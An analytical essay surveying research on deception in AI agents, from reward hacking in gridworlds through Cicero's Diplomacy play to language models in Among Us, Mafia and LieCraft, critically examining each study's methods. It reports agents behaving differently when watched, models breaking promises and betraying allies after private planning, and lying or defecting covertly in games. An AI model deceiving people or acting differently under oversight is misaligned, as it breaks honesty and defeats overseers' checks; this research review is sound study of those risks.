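In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of the gridworlds. In the absent-supervisor task, all four preferred the short way whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one, which always deducts points for the tile. Its visible score is close to the 32 points an agent would get by always taking the short way, and well below the 44 it would get by cheating only when unwatched.

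The models' behavior wasn't deception, and it was hardly disobedience, because the prompt showed them the board and the available moves without explaining the goal, the rewards or the forbidden tile. In another gridworld, the agent is supposed to sail laps around a track, and explaining this to one model raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Good scores could also be misleading. One model did well on a test of whether agents accept being switched off, but only because it misidentified the off-switch tile as an item to collect.

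Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models on the visible score. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 points on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one. They conclude that it had locked into the shortcut, but an agent that always took the shortcut could average only 32 and 17. Given the payoffs in the table above, scores of 40 and 25 fit an agent that takes the long way in about two-thirds of watched runs and never when unwatched. The figures are approximate and the training had not fully settled, but they suggest that this model, like the small networks of 2017, was learning to behave differently when watched. Çağatan and Zhao leave to later work the question of whether such training affects agents that write code or use tools.

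### Does a simple case isolate the mechanism?

The usual defence of these experiments is that a simple world makes the cause of a behaviour easy to see. *AI Risk Demos*, an essay about a block-pushing world that Armstrong designed in 2015, argues that with such models there is no need to ask whether an AI has evil intent, because bad behaviour follows predictably from simple optimisation.

One way to test this defence is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour disappears. In the absent-supervisor task, suppose the agent can't tell whether the supervisor is there. If the supervisor is present with probability q, the short way scores 47 − 30q on average and the long way still scores 41. The long way is better whenever q is above 0.2, so at the original rate of one half, an agent that maximises its score would never cross the tile. The cheating depends on the agent knowing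 when it is watched, and Leike and colleagues suggest unpredictable inspections as a possible remedy. The robot experiment also passes this test, since Mitri and colleagues compared robots whose flashing could evolve with robots whose flashing couldn't.

Trazzi's game is less informative. Moving the agent's starting square broke its behaviour, so the agent had memorised a route, which is of little interest to anyone worried about a treacherous turn.

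Even where the defence succeeds, these experiments show only that optimisation can find deceptive or concealing behaviour when it is rewarded, without anyone programming it and without any model of another's beliefs. We can't infer from them how often other systems will deceive, because the designers chose the rewards. For example, lengthening the short way by six steps would remove the reason to cheat.

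Most of the agents also started with no habits, whereas developers train frontier models to be honest before anyone puts them in a game. The negotiators come closest to testing whether honest habits survive, because they imitated people who were generally honest, and pursuing points still led them to feign interest. But imitating honest people is much weaker than training a model to avoid deception.

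Some researchers worry that a frontier model might deceive people in pursuit of a goal that nobody rewarded. The small agents offer little evidence about this, because their deceptions earned points, chips or food under rules their designers wrote.

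## What did Diplomacy show, from Cicero to today's language models?

The small trained agents deceived through moves, bets or, at most, demands for items such as hats. *Diplomacy* let researchers study promises made to people in ordinary English. The best-known player is Cicero, which Meta published in 2022. Its record is disputed because its developers had tried to make it honest.

Promises between the seven powers are not binding, and all orders take effect at once, so a player who trusts a false promise finds out too late to respond that turn.

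The scoring affects how much a player gains from betrayal. Cicero's games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Unless somebody had won outright, each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of its number of supply centres. If a player has 10 centres, its ally has 8, and the others have 6, 4, 3 and 3, the player's share is 100/234, or 43%. Taking one centre from the ally on the last turn raises it to 121/240, or 50%, and the ally can't retaliate. Earlier in the game, the same betrayal could lose the player years of support.

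### How Cicero worked

Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explained in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the planner began by predicting what each player would do. It started from a model that imitated human players, given the board and the conversation so far, and shifted the predictions towards moves that would benefit the player making them. It then chose the move for Cicero with the highest value of

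expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability that a human would play this move after this conversation)

Only the second term in the formula favours keeping a promise. Suppose that, after a promise of peace, the imitation model gives an 80% chance to a peaceful move and 8% to an attack. The term then lowers the attack's score by 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, relative to the peaceful move. If the whole game is worth 1 point, Cicero will attack whenever doing so adds more than 0.007 to its expected score. This threshold is small compared with the 0.143 an average player scores, so Cicero's promises had little effect on its moves.

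The planner passed the language model an "intent", which consisted of Cicero's planned moves and moves for the other player. It chose the other player's moves to help Cicero as much as possible while still being plausible for that player.

The language model learned from almost 13 million messages, many of them dishonest, sent in 40,408 online games. To keep it from learning to lie, the researchers labelled each message with the moves it seemed to propose, whatever the sender did afterwards. If a player promised to leave Belgium alone and then attacked it, they still labelled the message with moves that left Belgium alone. The model therefore learned to write peaceful messages when it was given peaceful plans.

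These labels came from another model. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they filtered that model's training data to remove the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They identified these turns by estimating how likely each was to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

Filters then checked each message. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely, and in a small test it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A third filter estimated how the recipient would respond to each of eight possible messages. When the choice mattered enough, it dropped the three that would make Cicero's planned moves least valuable. If Cicero was about to attack England, for example, a message that prompted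 England to defend itself would score badly. This filter could therefore favor messages that hid Cicero's plans, even when the language model wrote nothing false.

Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message. When negotiations ended, it played the latest plan.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiations, against 82 people who didn't know that one of the players was an AI. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

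### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but Park and colleagues examined transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar".

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to help England if another power moved in there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise.

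This would be the natural reading for a human player, but for Cicero it depends on what the plan was when it wrote to England. If the plan already included the attack, the promise contradicted it and got past the filter meant to catch such contradictions. The filter for strategic value may even have helped select the promise, since a reassured England is easier to attack. In that case, Cicero would have sent England a false message partly because of the message's predicted effect on England, which is close to intending a false belief.

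But the plan may have been peaceful at that moment. Cicero's agreement with Germany didn't bind the planner, which made a new plan after every message. If England's reply showed trust, the planner would have predicted a weaker defence, and an attack would have become more attractive. Each message could have matched the plan when Cicero sent it, and England would still have ended up with a false belief that helped Cicero.

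The promise may also not have corresponded to any plan. An intent was a list of moves, which can't express a conditional promise such as "I will defend you if somebody invades". A model that imitated people supplied the intent's moves for later turns, so a promise about next season didn't reflect what the planner would choose then.

The transcript doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but a record of the plan behind each message could. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't model how messages affected a relationship over the game. This is some evidence against a long-term scheme, since Cicero had no obvious way to befriend England in order to exploit the friendship several turns later.

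In a Reddit discussion in December 2022, before Park and colleagues published their account, Cicero's makers, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that you could see Cicero had meant its messages when it sent them. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff also said that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. He said it had learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly.

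This reply is plausible for many broken promises, but it doesn't address the North Sea exchange. Even if it's right, Cicero was still an unreliable ally. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a system regularly causes false beliefs that serve its goals, so Cicero could qualify without ever planning a lie. If the definition requires intent, showing that Cicero deceived would take evidence from its plans.

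In another of their examples, a player asked Cicero where it had been after a ten-minute outage, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. No plan lay behind this false statement, because Cicero's intents contained only moves. Its language model tended to invent personal details, a habit it had learned from people's messages, and the researchers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. They had also chosen not to tell the players that they were facing an AI, so the false belief that Cicero was human came from the experiment's design.

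### Did it win by talking?

If Cicero had won by deceiving people, its victories would be evidence of skill at deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's success came from its messages or its moves.

The first experiment consisted of 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. They used ordinary language in a third of the games. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest, the system replaced their messages with random ones from old human games. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, and the uncertainty range included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more supply centres.

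The researchers then ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. The 69 human players knew there were bots in the game. Before negotiating, they recorded their intended moves, and they marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they thought were lies. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games, compared with the roughly 14 expected by chance given that Cicero held 99 of the 168 places. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than the humans did with each of the seven powers, which is better evidence of its strength.

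Cicero was less persuasive than human players. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good because it knew what moves to make, but that it struggled to be "really convincing or duplicitous".

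Cicero's honesty was harder to measure. An automatic detector compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, but only about half of the flagged cases were real. The detector also missed broader promises, such as an alliance, and couldn't distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

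Human players, however, judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Their suspicions are weak evidence, because in messages between humans they suspected 162 lies and were right about only five. They also lied to Cicero more often than to each other, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

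These results make it hard to attribute Cicero's victories to deception. They don't show that talking was useless against people, because nobody played against a silent Cicero. A person who gets no reply from a neighbour might well attack it. The copies in the first experiment were also hard to persuade, so messages were less likely to matter there.

### General language models at the same board

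Cicero needed a planner and training on human games. By 2025, general language models could play whole games of *Diplomacy* from text descriptions. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each tested model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2 scored highest across 20 games.

To measure reliability, the researchers analysed eight games for each of four models. They used GPT-4o to find promises in the messages, and again to decide whether the next orders kept them. The rates of broken promises were:

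| Model | Neutrality | Defence or non-aggression | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

The researchers suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most and broke those, but incompetence could also explain this. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a valid order naming the right units and regions. The models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. The scoring counted a failure to act as a broken promise. It also treated phrases such as "Let's…" and "We should…" as possible promises, so it may have counted proposals that nobody had accepted.

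The reliability check compared three runs of the same judge at different settings on 50 messages. The runs agreed 84% of the time, which indicates that the judge was fairly consistent but not that it was right.

The models' overall rates of promise-breaking also differ partly because they made different kinds of promises. Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35%, but nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises and broken each kind at its own rate, it would have broken about 40% overall. Kimi-K2 still looks less reliable, especially in its promises not to attack.

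The harness prompted each model to write in its private diary whether it intended to keep its agreements. This could have helped to separate betrayal from error, but the judge was given only the promises and the orders. One betrayal looks deliberate from the diaries. Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy withdraw its armies, and Italy complied. Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway, after noting privately that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy.

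In a separate experiment, the researchers told models playing Turkey to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small, using an assigned method of persuasion. Lies improved a neighbour's attitude 11% of the time and did better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked 31% of the time. These results show that the models could deceive Mistral-Small when told to, but not whether they would have chosen to lie.

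### How the prompt and harness changed play

Small changes in instructions had large effects. Mistral-Small at first ordered its units to hold their positions 59% of the time. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that holding never wins and that units are "conquistadors, not castle guards", this fell to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from winning three games in ten to nine in ten. The researchers measured the effect on moves and victories but not on broken promises, so it's unclear whether the more aggressive models were also less honest.

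Even the basic prompts pushed the models towards conquest. They set "world domination" as the goal, called for aggressive expansion, and repeated before each set of orders that only reaching 18 supply centres counted as success. But the benchmark's scoring gave credit for surviving and holding territory. A model that believed its instructions would undervalue finishing second by staying loyal, so betrayal would look more worthwhile.

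The harness also affected what models remembered. It included a warning that they wouldn't see the full negotiations when writing orders and had to pass on important information in a summary. A model that left a promise out of its summary could forget the promise and break it. Cicero's planner, by contrast, received the conversation directly.

Negotiation could also hold back a strong player. o3 scored about the same as Kimi-K2 when messages were allowed, but was clearly ahead without them. The researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, general models may give more weight to relationships than Cicero's formula did.

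*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler game of conquest based on *Risk*, because *Diplomacy* rewards planning so heavily. Four players with secret objectives fight over 12 territories and make private, non-binding deals. Models normally won 22.2% of games, but only 12.3% when they couldn't negotiate, so negotiation mattered more than it had among the copies of Cicero.

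O'Neill and colleagues looked for deception in the private reasons models wrote alongside their messages. They found it in 20.2% of negotiations for a mixed group of models and 31.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini kept 77.7% of its agreements, compared with 65.4% for human players. A model can mislead its partners about its aims and still keep its agreements, so counting broken promises would have made Gemini look more honest than reading its private reasons did.

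Telling models to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7%. Telling them instead to bargain harder or to ask for more support raised it to 30.9% in each case, a difference of three wins over 162 games. Most of the improvement may therefore not have required deception, though the comparison is rough because the models told to bargain harder were not told to be honest.

### What a specialised system can show

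Cicero shows that an agent can break promises even if each one matches its plan at the time, because it later revises the plan. The same problem could affect a general model that works over many steps. For example, a purchasing agent might sincerely tell a supplier that it will place an order, then cancel an hour later when it finds a cheaper offer, after the supplier has turned other customers away. Checking the original message for honesty wouldn't prevent this. The agent would also have to give weight to its promise when deciding whether to cancel.

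We can't infer from Cicero how often general models would behave this way. Its planner learned the value of positions by playing for points, and its language model never chose a move. In a general model, the same network reads the goal, makes the promise and chooses the action, usually after its developers have trained it to be honest. Researchers also have less direct access to a general model's plans. Cicero's intent was the plan its program would carry out unless that plan changed, whereas a general model's diary is more text from the same network, and the model's next move may not follow from what it wrote.

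The remedies differ too. Meta could have made Cicero follow its conversations more closely by raising the 0.003 in its formula, but Cicero would then also have copied people's weaker moves. A general model has no such number, so its developers have to rely on instructions and training.

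## What have hidden-role games measured in language models?

Since 2023, researchers have used hidden-role games to compare how well language models deceive. Unlike a *Diplomacy* player, who can win while keeping every promise, an impostor in these games can't win if it admits its role, so any model playing the impostor gains a lot by deceiving. The results mostly reflect how well a model plays a deceptive role that the rules assign to it, which depends on much besides skill at deception.

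### A killer in a locked house

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) put language models in a text game inspired by Mafia and Among Us. The players start in a locked house and search its rooms for a key, but one of them is secretly a killer. After each murder, every survivor makes a statement and then votes on whom to banish. The innocent players win by escaping or by banishing the killer.

O'Gara ran the game with and without the discussion. When GPT-3 Curie, an early model, controlled the players, witnesses to the murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time after one. These witnesses already knew who the killer was, so the drop is fairly direct evidence that the killer's denials worked on some of them. It isn't conclusive, because the discussion also gave a weak model a longer prompt to follow. Witnesses controlled by GPT-3.5 always voted for the killer,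 whatever it said. Overall, discussion helped the innocent players. In Curie's games, it raised the killer's chance of banishment from 33% to 55%, because witnesses could tell the others what they had seen.

O'Gara then compared stronger and weaker models as killers against the same innocent players. The more advanced killer escaped banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models did better than GPT-3 models in all 16 comparisons between them, but the more advanced killer did better in only two of the eight comparisons within the same generation. When the record of the game grew too long for the GPT-3 models, the software cut out the earliest turns, so some of their weakness as killers may have been due to poor memory.

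### Rating deceivers in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested 18 models that were popular in April 2025 in 2,054 games of their text version of Among Us, with different models playing together in each game. Players move between the rooms of a spaceship, and only impostors can travel through its vents. Anyone in the room sees a kill and can report it, so an impostor does best to kill a crewmate who is alone. At each turn, a model writes a summary of what it remembers, a plan and an action.

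The prompt contains no sample lies, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso emphasise that the models devise their own deceptions. This is largely true of what impostors say in meetings, but the game lists faking a task as an available action, so the models did not devise that form of deception themselves.

To rank the models, the researchers adapted the Elo ratings used in chess. Every model starts at 1500 and has one rating as an impostor, called Deception Elo, and another as a crewmate, called Detection Elo. If an impostor's rating is R and the crewmates' average rating is C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

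E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, its rating becomes

R + 32 × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose that an impostor rated 1600 faces crewmates who average 1500. Then E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. If the impostor wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and if it loses, it drops about 20.5. The calculation uses only the result. An impostor gains the same 11.5 points whether it talked its way out of an accusation, killed so efficiently that nobody called a meeting, or survived until the game ran out of steps.

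### Are reasoning models better at deceiving than at detecting?

Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher Deception Elo than the others but similar Detection Elo. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso infer that frontier models are improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception.

The game's design could produce much of this pattern, because each game has two impostors and five crewmates. If a team's strength is the average of its members' skill, replacing an average player with a better one raises the impostors' strength by half the difference in skill, but the crewmates' by only a fifth. A model equally good at both roles would then stand out two and a half times as much when it played the impostor. Real teams don't simply average their skills, since one perceptive crewmate may persuade the rest, but that crewmate still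 needs the others' votes.

Later studies haven't found a consistent advantage for deceiving. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, had 12 models play a version of Among Us set in Minecraft. Over 1,152 matches, models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. *SocialGym* (2026), which rated models in several hidden-role games, found that some did better in the deceptive role and others in the detecting role, even within the same game. In Resistance, a game about hidden saboteurs, GPT-5-mini was the best model on the loyal side but middling as a saboteur.

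More reasoning can even hurt an impostor. When Ahn and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini's impostor matches at a high reasoning setting, its win rate fell from 58% to 21%. The model kept postponing kills to avoid witnesses, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks. The rerun had only 24 matches, but it illustrates how a lower win rate can reflect excessive caution about killing rather than worse lying.

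Trivial features of a game can also affect who wins. In 14,000 games of their small version of Mafia, Costa and Vicente found that the mafioso won 41% of the time when it spoke last, compared with 35% overall. Players named Bob won about two percentage points more often than players named Diana.

### Vague answers or outright lies?

Milkowski and Weninger studied how impostors mislead other players in 1,100 games with four to eight players and up to three impostors. Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, played every role, and Google's Gemini classified what the players said in meetings. Of the statements labelled as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, such as a player saying they had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened. Another 2.2% were falsifications and 0.7% were concealment. Gemini couldn't classify the rest.

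The amount of equivocation in a game didn't predict whether the impostors won, and neither did the amount of lying or concealment. Games with more ejections had more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so the players make more statements of every kind.

The 91.2% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but when nine in ten statements are classified as equivocation, a coder who chose that category every time would agree with Gemini about as often. Milkowski and Weninger also report these categories for crewmates, who had much less to hide, so the classifier may have been detecting vagueness in general.

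Ahn and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They used an AI judge to label deceptive acts in 192 of their matches. About 92% of the spoken acts were falsifications, such as false alibis and false accusations, and only about 1% were equivocation. They suggest that impostors who can also mislead through their movements have less need for vague talk. This could explain why the impostors equivocated less, but not why they lied so much when they spoke.

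The two studies used different models and defined their categories differently, and it's unclear which difference explains the contrast. Ahn and colleagues count hedging as concealment, for example, though falsification would still be far ahead if they counted it as equivocation. Researchers have no agreed scale that would settle the question. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), an analysis of Werewolf dialogue that language models wrote in Chinese, acknowledges that earlier research on AI deception doesn't validate the paper's own measures.

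### A comparison with human players

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared language models with people at the game Mafia. GPT-4o agents played 35 games in groups of ten, each with two mafia members, in a text chat where they chose when to speak. The human transcripts came from 28 games among people recruited online. The researchers removed the players' roles from both sets of transcripts and asked another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to name the two mafia members. It got at least one right in 52% of the AI games and 59% of the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the language models were better deceivers than the people.

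The gap is too small to support this. Random guessing would have succeeded 38% of the time in the AI games and 40% in the human games, which had slightly fewer players. The detector read each game several times, each time up to the end of a different day, which produced 111 predictions for the AI games and 87 for the human ones. Even if these predictions had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Among the few games that lasted four days, the detector did better on the AI transcripts.

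The AI games were also much longer than the human ones. The GPT-4o agents averaged 110 words per message, while the people averaged six, so a typical AI game ran to about 30,000 words and a typical human game to about 430. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length confused the detector, because its accuracy improved as it read more days of a game. But a detector can find a mafioso only if the mafioso sounds different from the bystanders. When one model writes every part in the same long-winded style, its mafiosi may blend in without any special skill at deception.

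GPT-4o dates from 2024, so even a larger gap would tell us little about current models. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes matches between newer models in Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which the evil players know who their teammates are. Patel saw the models carry out joint schemes that required inventive bluffing on the spot, although they were weaker at long-term strategy. The models played against each other, so the matches don't show how well they would deceive people.

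### The same model with different software

Ahn and colleagues designed their Minecraft game partly to find out how much an impostor's success depends on the harness, the software around the model. Eight players, two of them impostors, move through a three-dimensional map that they see as images. The researchers could vary five parts of the harness: the information the model received about its surroundings, its memory, its planning, whether it reflected after meetings, and whether its prompt included tactics.

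Information about the surroundings affected the results most. The standard harness gave each model the other players' positions as text, in addition to the image. Impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games. They rarely saw a target, and they lost track of it when it went around a corner. In the five games with GPT-4.1-mini, there were no bodies to report and therefore no meetings, so the impostors never had a chance to lie to the group. With the standard harness, the same model made three kills per game and won two of five games.

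All players had the position data in the main experiment, which consisted of 192 matches. The researchers tried every combination of two options for the impostors' memory, planning, reflection and prompt. GPT-4.1-mini played both sides in half of the matches, and Qwen3.6-27B played both sides in the other half. The impostors' win rates were:

| Part of the impostor's harness | First option | Second option |
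|---|---|---|
| Memory | Record of recent events: 49% | Running beliefs about each player: 42% |
| Planning | Long-term strategy: 50% | One step at a time: 41% |
| Reflection after meetings | On: 50% | Off: 41% |
| Prompt | Rules and role only: 49% | Deceptive tactics with examples: 42% |

Each percentage comes from 96 matches, and none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. The first three differences went in the same direction in repeat experiments with two other models, but those models did about ten percentage points better with the suggested tactics than without them. Whether the tactics help may therefore depend on the model.

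Changing the crewmates' harness could have a much larger effect. One harness gave them running beliefs and step-by-step planning, and another gave them a record of recent events and a long-term strategy. With GPT-4.1-mini, switching the crewmates from the first to the second cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%, although the impostors used the same set of harnesses in both cases. With Qwen3.6-27B, the same switch raised the impostors' win rate from 44% to 52%.

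The GPT-4.1-mini crewmates won all their games by finishing their tasks, so their higher win rate didn't come from catching liars. Across the whole experiment, crewmates won 105 matches, only seven of them by voting out the impostors. In a later test, Ahn and colleagues trained a small model to imitate play from games that crewmates had won. Against one opponent, its win rate rose from 25% to 56%, while the share of impostors that the crewmates ejected fell from 44% to 25%. Each condition had only 16 games, but a rating based on wins would have suggested that this model was better at detecting impostors.

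Much of the game was therefore a race between impostors killing crewmates and crewmates finishing tasks. Impostors' wins were most closely associated with killing when no witness was near and running away afterwards, and had almost no association with false alibis. The association with killing is unsurprising, since killing crewmates is the main way for impostors to win. Ahn and colleagues accept that some of the behaviour they label as deception may be competent play.

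Technical failures can also distort results. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) warns that an overloaded system can cause models to fail, and that the harness's fallback moves may then affect one side more than the other. Running more games wouldn't correct this bias. A win rate therefore depends on the model, its harness and its opponents, and researchers can't attribute it to the model alone unless they vary the other two.

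### What an impostor's score supports

A high score shows that a model could play the impostor successfully with a particular harness and against particular opponents. To show that it could deceive, researchers also need evidence that it gave another player a false belief. The witnesses' changed votes in O'Gara's study suggest that this happened. Transcripts in which impostors lie show that the models' honesty training didn't stop them from lying when a game gave them that role.

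The score doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive. A model that avoids deception outside games but follows the rules of this one would lie as an impostor, and so would a model that lies whenever lying is useful. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they measure capability, not willingness. They still defend the game as a stand-in for real situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goal. But the rules of Among Us give an impostor no credit for admitting failure or accepting a worse result. An agent at work can usually do either, and the people it works for may prefer that to a lie.

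Low scores are no easier to interpret, because a model that tries to deceive and fails could have the same win rate as one that confesses because it objects to lying. In one match that Ahn and colleagues describe, another player claimed that the impostor James was dead. Qwen3.5-9B, playing James, replied that it was the impostor and was standing right there in the cafeteria. The model was probably trying to deceive and doing it badly, since in other games it talked openly about coordinating an alibi with its partner.

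## Do models deceive when no one gives them a deceptive role?

Some researchers have studied games without the assigned role that makes an impostor's lies hard to interpret. In these games, a model can choose a side, keep or break a promise, or share or conceal a secret. Many models still deceive. To judge whether this shows a propensity to deceive, readers need to know what the model stood to lose by being honest and what else the prompt contained.

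### Choosing a side

In LieCraft, the game by Olson and colleagues, five players go on three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, and the defectors learn who the other defectors are. The players then pass round a hand of cards, and each plays one. Some cards help the mission and others harm it. The group sees the five played cards in shuffled order, so a defector can blame a harmful card on someone else or on bad luck. After up to five rounds, the cooperators can accuse one player of defecting.

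The same rules come in ten themes. In the insurance theme, for example, cooperators assess claims fairly and defectors try to deny as many as possible. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with twelve models from 2024 and 2025. The models chose to defect this often, overall and in five of the themes:

| Model | All ten themes | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Hospital | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
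| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 11% | 16% | 33% | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 10% | 1% | 3% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 61% | 3% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 17% | 5% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 20% | 58% | 3% | 19% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 43% | 43% | 28% | 44% | 15% |
| Gemma3-12B | 27% | 8% | 69% | 24% | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 28% | 46% | 34% | 20% | 27% | 31% |
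| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 43% | 52% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemma3-27B | 47% | 15% | 85% | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 87% | 77% | 71% | 84% |
| Average | 28% | 40% | 46% | 14% | 27% | 42% |

If models behave worse when they recognise a game, they should defect most in the fantasy theme. Nine of the twelve models did defect more there than overall. But Gemma3-27B defected in 15% of its fantasy missions and 88% of its policing missions, where defectors abuse their authority for personal gain. The overall rates also depend on how researchers count the criminal theme, where cooperators carry out a crime and defectors side with undercover police. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever defected outside the criminal and fantasy themes, so some of its few defections may have been attempts to do the right thing.

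The rewards favoured defectors. In the example that Olson and colleagues give, a defector gets 2 points for choosing the role and 5 more if the sabotage succeeds and nobody catches it. Cooperators gain 5 points for accusing a defector and lose 5 for accusing one of their own. The designers assume that these two outcomes are equally likely, at about 30% each, so the accusation is worth nothing on average. They also assume that a defector who plays carefully escapes about 70% of the time. Both roles earn the same from the cards themselves, which leaves the defector ahead by

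2 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5 points

All rewards double in the second mission and triple in the third. The published formula for comparing the two scores adds the sabotage bonus to the cooperators' side, but the scores' definitions put it on the defectors' side. The designers require defecting to earn 3 to 10 points more than cooperating. The example rewards meet this requirement only if the bonus's sign is corrected, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the game.

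A model that cared only about points would therefore defect nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected 80% of the time, which may show little more than that it understood the rewards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation is more informative, because the model gave up several points per mission by cooperating. Poor skill at defecting doesn't explain this choice, since Sonnet won nearly half the games in which it defected, more than any other model.

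Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models that they had altered to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected substantially more than the originals, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. Safety training had apparently made the original Gemma and DeepSeek models defect less. However, the altered models were also worse at winning, so the alteration may have made them less capable as well.

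Defectors rarely needed to lie outright. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, sorted their successful deceptive remarks into types. False statements made up 9% of these remarks for one model, 1% for another and none for the other ten. The models mostly steered the discussion or shifted blame. The defection rates therefore measure willingness to take a covert role, which may differ from willingness to say something false.

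### Keeping a promise that somebody else made

Shi and colleagues wrote promises for nine models, which could keep or break them. The six games included splitting a restaurant bill, fishing in a shared lake and contributing to a common fund. The models broke 56.6% of the promises overall, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then asked who would benefit from each broken promise if the other players kept theirs.

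| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model but harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the model | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The models seem to have preferred gains that didn't harm anyone. But the first two rows come largely from different games, so part of the gap may be due to the games themselves. In the restaurant and common-fund games, for instance, every profitable broken promise harms the group.

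The common-fund game also shows how the researchers' choice of promises can determine the result. Each player has five tokens and announces how many it will contribute. The fund grows by half and is divided equally, so in a group of three, a player gets back only half a token for each one it contributes. A player that wants as many tokens as possible should therefore contribute nothing, regardless of what it announced. The assigned promises run from zero to five tokens, so this player breaks five promises in six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke promises at exactly this rate. In the restaurant game, ordering the expensive dish is always in the player's interest, and a player that always orders it breaks half its promises, the same share that GPT-5 broke.

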